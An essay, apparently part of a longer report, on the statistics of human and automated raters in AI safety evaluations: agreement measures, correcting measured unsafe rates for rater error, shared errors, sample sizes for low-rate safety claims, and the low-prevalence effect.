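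Expert judgment about such arguments isn't especially consistent either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals, then converted the scores into choices between pairs. They estimate that researchers agree with the final labels 77% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54 if chance agreement is 50%. Research proposals differ from risk reports, but judging either requires weighing evidence on questions that no experiment can quickly settle. A reviewer's verdict that a risk is "low" is also a rating, and it is usually reported without any measure of its reliability.

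### Should someone fix a number now?

The best reason to set a minimum is that voluntary disclosure has worked badly. Fewer than half of the papers in Mei's review reported how well their raters agreed, and a developer whose raters agreed poorly has a reason to leave that out. A required minimum would force developers to measure agreement. Even a crude minimum would have stopped a developer from relying on harm ratings like those from the psychiatrists in Jafari's study, at least until the developer had found out whether the low reliability came from the rubric, the raters or a lack of variety in the responses.

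Other fields use thresholds that are partly arbitrary, such as COSMIN's minimum reliability of 0.70 for health questionnaires and the car industry's 2% limit on bad parts that inspectors miss. Researchers and manufacturers can still tell when they fail to meet them. A similar threshold for frontier models would at least require developers to explain any exceptions.

A minimum kappa, the obvious standard to set, would often give the wrong result. Kappa falls when unsafe responses are rare, so the same raters could meet a minimum of 0.60 on an artificial test and miss it on ordinary traffic. Raters who share a bias would also pass, and developers would be under pressure to exclude raters with different values.

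Developers could also meet the minimum by choosing what to measure. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by having researchers discuss their differences and revise their scores, and by keeping only labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence. Both steps are reasonable for a benchmark, which is meant to test AI models on questions with fairly clear answers. In a safety evaluation, they could remove the borderline responses that most need attention. A standard with a minimum would therefore have to require developers to measure agreement before any discussion and to report how many items they dropped.

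Researchers have proposed how many people should rate each response, which is a simpler question. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, a team from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology found that the usual three to five raters often aren't enough and that reliable results generally need more than ten. The team built a simulator from five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensive content. They used it to generate ratings for two models, one worse by a known amount, and tested thousands of ways to divide a budget between more responses and more raters per response.

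About 1,000 ratings were often enough if the team divided them well between the number of responses and the number of raters for each. Many responses with a few raters each worked better for checking results against a majority vote, while fewer responses with many more raters each worked better for capturing the range of opinion.

Ten is therefore useful as a warning against very small panels, but it is a poor universal rule. With ten raters per response, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only 100 responses. If 1% of responses are unsafe, the developer would expect to see one. Even if none of the 100 were unsafe and the raters made no mistakes, the result would only support a claim that the unsafe rate is below about 3%. Ten raters can also be too few. In Jafari's study, the ICC for a single psychiatrist rating severity of harm was only 0.186, and at that level a panel would need 18 psychiatrists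 to reach 0.80.

A single minimum for rater reliability would also have to cover claims that need very different evidence and different levels of reliability. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that an evaluation supports only claims that match what it measured. For example, a model that can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols can't necessarily help someone fix a failed experiment.

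For now, a fixed procedure seems more defensible than a fixed coefficient. Before anyone starts rating, a standard could require developers to state the claim, the largest rater error at which it would still hold, and the lowest acceptable result. After the rating, they would publish the full table of verdicts, including undecided and excluded items, and the raters' error rates on responses with known answers. Such a standard would go further than STREAM because a developer could fail by its own criteria. Developers might choose lenient criteria, so an outside body would need the power to reject them, as the FDA can reject an unconvincing study without having a minimum kappa. Once enough developers had published their figures, a regulator could set minimums for particular kinds of claim with some idea of what good raters can achieve.

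## How reliable must raters be for a specific safety claim?

How reliable raters must be depends on the claim, and a developer can calculate the required reliability when the claim is about a rate. Raters who miss 15% of unsafe responses may be good enough to show that unsafe responses are rare, if the developer has evidence that they miss no more than that.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

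Let *p* be the true share of unsafe responses, Se the raters' sensitivity and Sp their specificity. Raters correctly flag a share *p* · Se of all responses and wrongly flag a share (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp). The rate they report is therefore

measured rate = *p* · Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate:

*p* = (measured rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

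Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automated graders. In the invented example, Rater A flagged 16% of responses, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. The corrected rate is (0.16 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20, which is the true rate.

The correction is much less useful when unsafe responses are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are unsafe (0.1%), and raters have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. They flag 95 of the unsafe responses and 999 of the safe ones. The measured rate is 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate, mostly because of false alarms. If the true rate doubled, the measured rate would rise only to 1.19%.

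To correct for this, the developer would have to know the specificity almost exactly. If it is really 98.9% and the developer assumes 99%, the corrected rate would be 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Even a test on 10,000 responses known to be safe would leave a margin of error of about ±0.2 percentage points on the specificity, which is twice the rate the developer wants to measure.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a real example of this limit, using an AI judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. In a test, the judge correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%. Any measured rate of similar pairs below 3.2% therefore gives a negative corrected rate, which the researchers set to zero. Such a zero means that the rate is too low for the judge to measure, and some pairs may still be similar.

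*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also magnifies other errors when Se + Sp − 1 is small. If Se + Sp − 1 is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate. No formula can recover the true defect rate from the results of a grader that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents in which the automated grader reported no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

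A more practical solution to false alarms is to have a second, more careful group re-examine every flagged response. In the example, they would read 1,094 responses instead of 100,000. If they recognize 99% of the false alarms, only about ten remain. This can't catch the five unsafe responses that were never flagged, so the developer still has to know the first raters' sensitivity.

### What does 75% agreement imply?

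Agreement gives a rough idea of how often raters are wrong, but only with strong assumptions. Suppose two raters each err on a share *e* of responses, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

If they are right more often than not, this gives

*e* = [1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

At 75% agreement, about what OpenAI's clinicians achieved, each rater's error rate, *e*, is 14.6%. A majority vote of three raters is wrong when at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or 5.8%. A majority vote of five is wrong on 2.5% of responses.

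Majority voting is much less effective if the raters share some errors. In the last column of this table, all raters are wrong about the same 5% of responses, and their other errors are independent.

| | All errors independent | 5% of responses fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 75% | 75% |
| One rater is wrong | 14.6% | 19.8% |
| A majority of three is wrong | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| A majority of nine is wrong | 0.5% | 5.6% |

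The developer sees 75% agreement in both cases. With shared errors, no number of extra raters can bring the error rate below 5%.

Shared errors can be very common, at least among AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine leading models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. Together, the models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. People may be more varied than language models, though perhaps not when they all come from one clinic or one training session.

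A developer with some known unsafe responses can measure how much of the error is shared. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, did something similar by showing people the same images twice and counting how often they missed the same target both times. If *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are the two miss rates and *P*<sub>12</sub> is the share missed both times, the share of targets that the person would never find is

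*d* = (*P*<sub>12</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>12</sub>)

In their first experiment, a simple search for a letter T among Ls, *d* was close to zero, so a second look would have caught most of the misses. The formula also works for two raters. If each misses 20% of the known unsafe responses and both miss the same 12%, then *d* is 0.08 / 0.72, or 11%. Adding more raters like these could reduce the misses from 20% to about 11%, but no further.

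Without known answers, we can't calculate two raters' sensitivity, even from the full table of their verdicts. In each row below, the two raters are equally accurate and err independently. In all three rows, 9% of responses are flagged by both raters, 18% by only one, and 73% by neither.

| Truly unsafe | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 20% | 66% | 94% | 82% |
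| 36% | 50% | 100% | 82% |

Two raters' verdicts give two independent numbers, the share of outputs that both flag and the share that both pass. These are too few to determine the three quantities the developer wants to know: the unsafe rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. A third rater provides enough numbers to solve for all three, but only if the developer assumes that the raters' errors are independent. That assumption rules out shared errors, which are the main danger.

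### Fewer than 1 in 1,000

Suppose a developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a model's responses to users in crisis are unsafe. The claim could be wrong because the raters are worse than they seem, or because the sample happened to contain unusually few unsafe responses. The developer can allow a 2.5% chance of each error.

1. **Test the raters.** Raters with a sensitivity of 95% would catch all of 72 unsafe responses with a probability of 0.95<sup>72</sup>, or 2.5%. A perfect score on 72 known unsafe responses therefore supports a sensitivity above 95%.
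2. **Rate a sample.** If 1 in 1,000 responses is unsafe and raters catch 95% of those, they will find 0.95 per 1,000. The chance of finding none in *n* responses is (1 − 0.00095)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 2.5% when *n* is about 3,900. If the raters find no unsafe responses in a sample that large, the claim is supported.

The two chances of error add up to at most 5%, so the joint confidence is at least 95%. This method is slightly stricter than a pass-or-fail test needs to be. If the developer commits in advance to making the claim only after two perfect results, 59 known unsafe responses and about 3,150 sampled ones are enough. The stricter method also works when the results are imperfect and the developer has to report a limit for each.

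Finding no unsafe responses here means that none are still judged unsafe after a second group re-examines the ones the first group flagged. With a specificity of 99%, the first group would wrongly flag about 39 of the 3,900 responses, and the second group would have to clear all of them. The second group might also clear a response that is unsafe. The 72 known unsafe responses should therefore go through both stages and count as caught only if both groups flag them. If each stage catches 97% of the unsafe responses it receives, both stages together catch about 94%.

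These raters could support the claim even though they would score very poorly on kappa, the usual standard. If 0.1% of responses were truly unsafe, two of these raters would agree on 98% of responses, but their kappa would be about 0.08, because kappa falls when unsafe responses are rare.

The next table shows how the requirement changes with the sensitivity that the developer is able to demonstrate.

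| Demonstrated sensitivity | Known unsafe responses, all caught | Sampled responses, none unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 6 | 7,400 |
| Above 80% | 17 | 4,600 |
| Above 90% | 36 | 4,100 |
| Above 95% | 72 | 3,900 |
| Above 99% | 368 | 3,700 |

Raters who catch only half of the unsafe responses can support a safety claim as well as raters who catch them all, but the developer needs about twice as large a sample. Raising the share caught from 95% to 99% reduces the sample by fewer than 200 responses and requires almost 300 more responses known to be unsafe.

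Majority voting is also a poor use of money here. Suppose raters with 75% agreement catch 85% of unsafe responses, and the developer can demonstrate this. With one rater per response, supporting the claim takes about 4,300 readings, plus a second look at roughly 650 flagged responses. Using the majority vote of three raters raises sensitivity to 94% and reduces the sample to 3,900 responses, but each response needs three readings, for a total of almost 12,000.

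If raters catch 95 of 100 known unsafe responses, the lower limit on their sensitivity is about 89%, and the sample has to grow to about 4,200 responses. For the claim to hold even with one confirmed unsafe response, the sample has to be about 5,900. The developer has to choose the sample size before starting, because extending the sample after each failure would give the model extra chances to pass.

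The model also has to be much safer than the claim requires to have a good chance of producing no unsafe responses in a sample of 3,900. If its true unsafe rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, that chance is only about one in seven. At 1 in 10,000, it is about two in three.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The 72 responses are really unsafe, by the same definition that the claim uses.
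- They resemble the unsafe responses that the model actually produces. If half of those are of a kind that the test left out and raters never notice, the sample supports a limit of only about 2 in 1,000.
- The 3,900 responses are a random sample of the conversations that the claim covers. Ten responses from each of 390 conversations would be weaker evidence, because responses in the same conversation tend to be safe or unsafe together.
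- The model doesn't change between the sample and the claim.
- Raters are as likely to notice an unsafe response in the sample as in the test.

The last assumption is weakest if the developer tests raters on a separate set in which many responses are unsafe, because in the real sample a rater might read for days without seeing an unsafe one.

### Do raters miss more when unsafe responses are rare?

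People who search images are much more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) drew attention to the problem in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* because airport screeners and radiologists search images for rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in the 2005 study missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

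People can miss extremely rare targets far more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), detection fell steadily with the logarithm of how often a target appeared. Players of the study's search game looked for 78 illegal items and spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Thirty of the items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those only 27% of the time.

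If raters caught 95% of unsafe responses in the test but only 70% in the sample, 3,900 clean responses would support a limit of 1.4 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, which is a tolerable error. If they caught only 27% in the sample, the limit would be 3.5 in 1,000, and the original claim would be seriously misleading. Supporting that claim would then take about 13,700 clean responses.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found that when targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. They don't consistently get worse at telling targets from other things. The shift toward wanting stronger evidence was large, and it was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of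 the studies used target rates between 2 and 5%, with little evidence below 1%. Smaller studies also tended to find bigger effects, which may mean that some weaker results were never published.

The effect might be weaker or even reversed when people rate a chatbot's responses instead of looking for a knife in a suitcase, because raters seldom get immediate feedback and the boundary of "unsafe" is often unclear. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes earlier experiments with vague categories and no feedback. When blue dots became rare, people started calling purple dots blue, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they judged more of the ambiguous ones unethical. Raters who did this would flag more safe responses, which wastes time but doesn't hide unsafe ones.

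Lyu and colleagues had novices and medical professionals identify abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed much. The result without feedback is somewhat reassuring, but 20% is not rare, and the participants didn't know the rate. In other studies that Lyu and colleagues cite, people who knew that targets were rare became more reluctant to report them even without feedback. Raters of a commercial chatbot usually know that most of its responses are harmless.

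Two studies used tasks closer to what raters do. In *Hacking The Human*, which used an email task, attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up only 1% of messages. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems, and they also missed more positive cases when those cases were rare. Combining several people's labels usually reduced the misses, but not in one condition where 10% of cases were positive and individuals missed more than half of those. When individuals miss that many, majority voting increases the misses. If nine people each independently miss 55% of positive cases, their majority vote misses 62%.

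*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If the same is true when raters read responses, a second rater who checks the responses the first rater passed will catch many of the misses.

### Mixing known unsafe responses into the sample

The developer can largely avoid the problem by hiding the 72 known unsafe responses among the 3,900 sampled ones. Raters then judge both sets under the same conditions, with similar fatigue and with unsafe responses making up about 2% of what they see. Their score on the known responses therefore measures how well they did during the real work rather than on a separate test.

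The hidden responses may also make raters more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of images. When the researchers scattered 50 extra images with targets among the 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed rare. A later experiment suggested that the extra images helped because they made targets seem more common, not because they came with feedback. A developer could therefore leave out the feedback, which might reveal to raters which responses were planted.

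In another of the experiments, people searched for two letters, and how much the extra images helped them find each letter depended on how often it appeared in those images. Players of the search game also missed the items that were individually rare. Planting blatant instructions for self-harm may therefore do little to help raters notice a warm reply that subtly supports a delusion, so the developer should plant every kind of unsafe response it worries about.

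Planting known cases may not work better than other methods. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that a team led by Wolfe had tried several remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. The bursts also raised false alarms, but that would be acceptable here because someone re-examines every flag.

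Planted responses measure raters' sensitivity whether or not they also improve it. If they do improve it, the measured figure no longer applies once the developer removes them, so routine monitoring of the model would need its own planted responses.

### Claims that one model is safer than another

Random errors make the difference between two models look smaller. If raters have the same sensitivity and specificity for both, then

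measured difference = true difference × (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose 30% of the old model's responses and 20% of the new model's are unsafe, and raters label both safe and unsafe responses correctly 85% of the time. They would label 36% of the old model's responses and 29% of the new model's as unsafe. The measured difference would be 7 percentage points instead of 10, and the relative reduction would be 19% instead of 33%.

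Unequal errors can create a difference where none exists, as in the earlier example of raters who missed more of a new model's failures. If both models have the same unsafe rate *p*, the new model appears better by

*p*(Se<sub>old</sub> − Se<sub>new</sub>) + (1 − *p*)(Sp<sub>new</sub> − Sp<sub>old</sub>)

When unsafe responses are uncommon, a difference in raters' specificity between two models matters more than an equal difference in sensitivity, because most responses are safe and specificity affects how those are rated. If 5% of each model's responses are unsafe, and raters wrongly flag 4% of the old model's safe responses but only 2% of the new one's, the measured unsafe rate will fall by almost two percentage points even though the true rate hasn't changed.

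By the same reasoning, rater bias could explain the whole 39% reduction in undesired mental-health responses if OpenAI's clinicians never flagged an acceptable response and caught 90% of GPT-4o's undesired responses but only 55% of GPT-5's. That is a large gap, though Wen's raters showed a similar one. Testing the clinicians on about 25 known failures from each model would usually reveal a gap that size. To rule out a smaller bias, a developer needs about 100 known failures from each model, which is enough to measure the gap in sensitivity to within ten points.

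According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a developer can reuse an automated grader's error rates from one model for a second model only if the grader makes errors equally often on both.

Correcting the scores for each test condition separately can remove most of an apparent difference between them. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer found an 11.3-point difference between two conditions. Correction reduced this to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. There was too little known-answer data to tell whether the conditions differed, so the paper rightly concludes that the corrected result can't support a headline claim.

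### More responses or more raters?

In several papers, researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied how to divide a fixed budget between responses and raters. The advice to use more than ten raters comes from *Forest vs Tree* by Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025).

Pandita and colleagues simulated two models and compared them. One answered in the same proportions as people did, and the other mixed some noise into its answers. For three of the five datasets, the table gives the smallest budget needed to show reliably that the first model was better when noise made up 30% of the mixture.

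| Dataset | Comparing majority votes | Comparing the full spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Offensive content, 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Three to five raters per response are often a poor choice both for majority votes and for measuring the spread of opinion. For majority votes, second and third opinions on a response were less useful than a first opinion on a new one. Five raters are also far too few to measure the spread of opinion. If 30% of all potential raters consider a response unsafe, the share among five of them will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. Even the majority vote is unreliable on divisive responses. When opinion is split 60:40, a panel of five picks the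 minority view 32% of the time, and a panel of 25 still does so 15% of the time. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, similarly describe small panels as giving neither enough breadth nor enough depth.

Numerical scores can require more raters. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even with 1,000 items, distinguishing two similar models by their average error took at least 25 raters per item. When the researchers compared the models only by which one was closer to the human average on each item, adding items helped more than adding raters.

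Both studies treated every rating as if it came from a new person. Real raters score many responses, and a strict rater is strict on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real people along with their ratings. For average error on DICES, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100, the largest number they tested. For majority votes on toxic comments, the total number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500.

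*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), an earlier study, found that one rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many. This seems to count against collecting more ratings per document, but the study compared one rating with two, not with 50, and its goal was to rank systems, so the finding is consistent with the results for majority votes.

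The small budgets in the table may also be too small for testing a real model. At 80 ratings per conversation, 500 ratings cover only about six conversations. That was enough in the simulation because the worse model was slightly worse on every item. A real model may be fine on 999 responses and dangerous on one, and a sample of six conversations would almost certainly miss the dangerous response. Pandita and colleagues also haven't tested their 2025 recommendations on newly collected ratings.

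For the claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, the developer can therefore have one person read each of the 3,900 sampled responses, but should have several people examine each flagged response. Even more people should decide which responses belong among the 72, because an error there affects the sensitivity on which the whole claim depends. If experts disagree about whether a response is unsafe, the developer can leave it out of the 72, but must then state that the claim covers only clearer failures.
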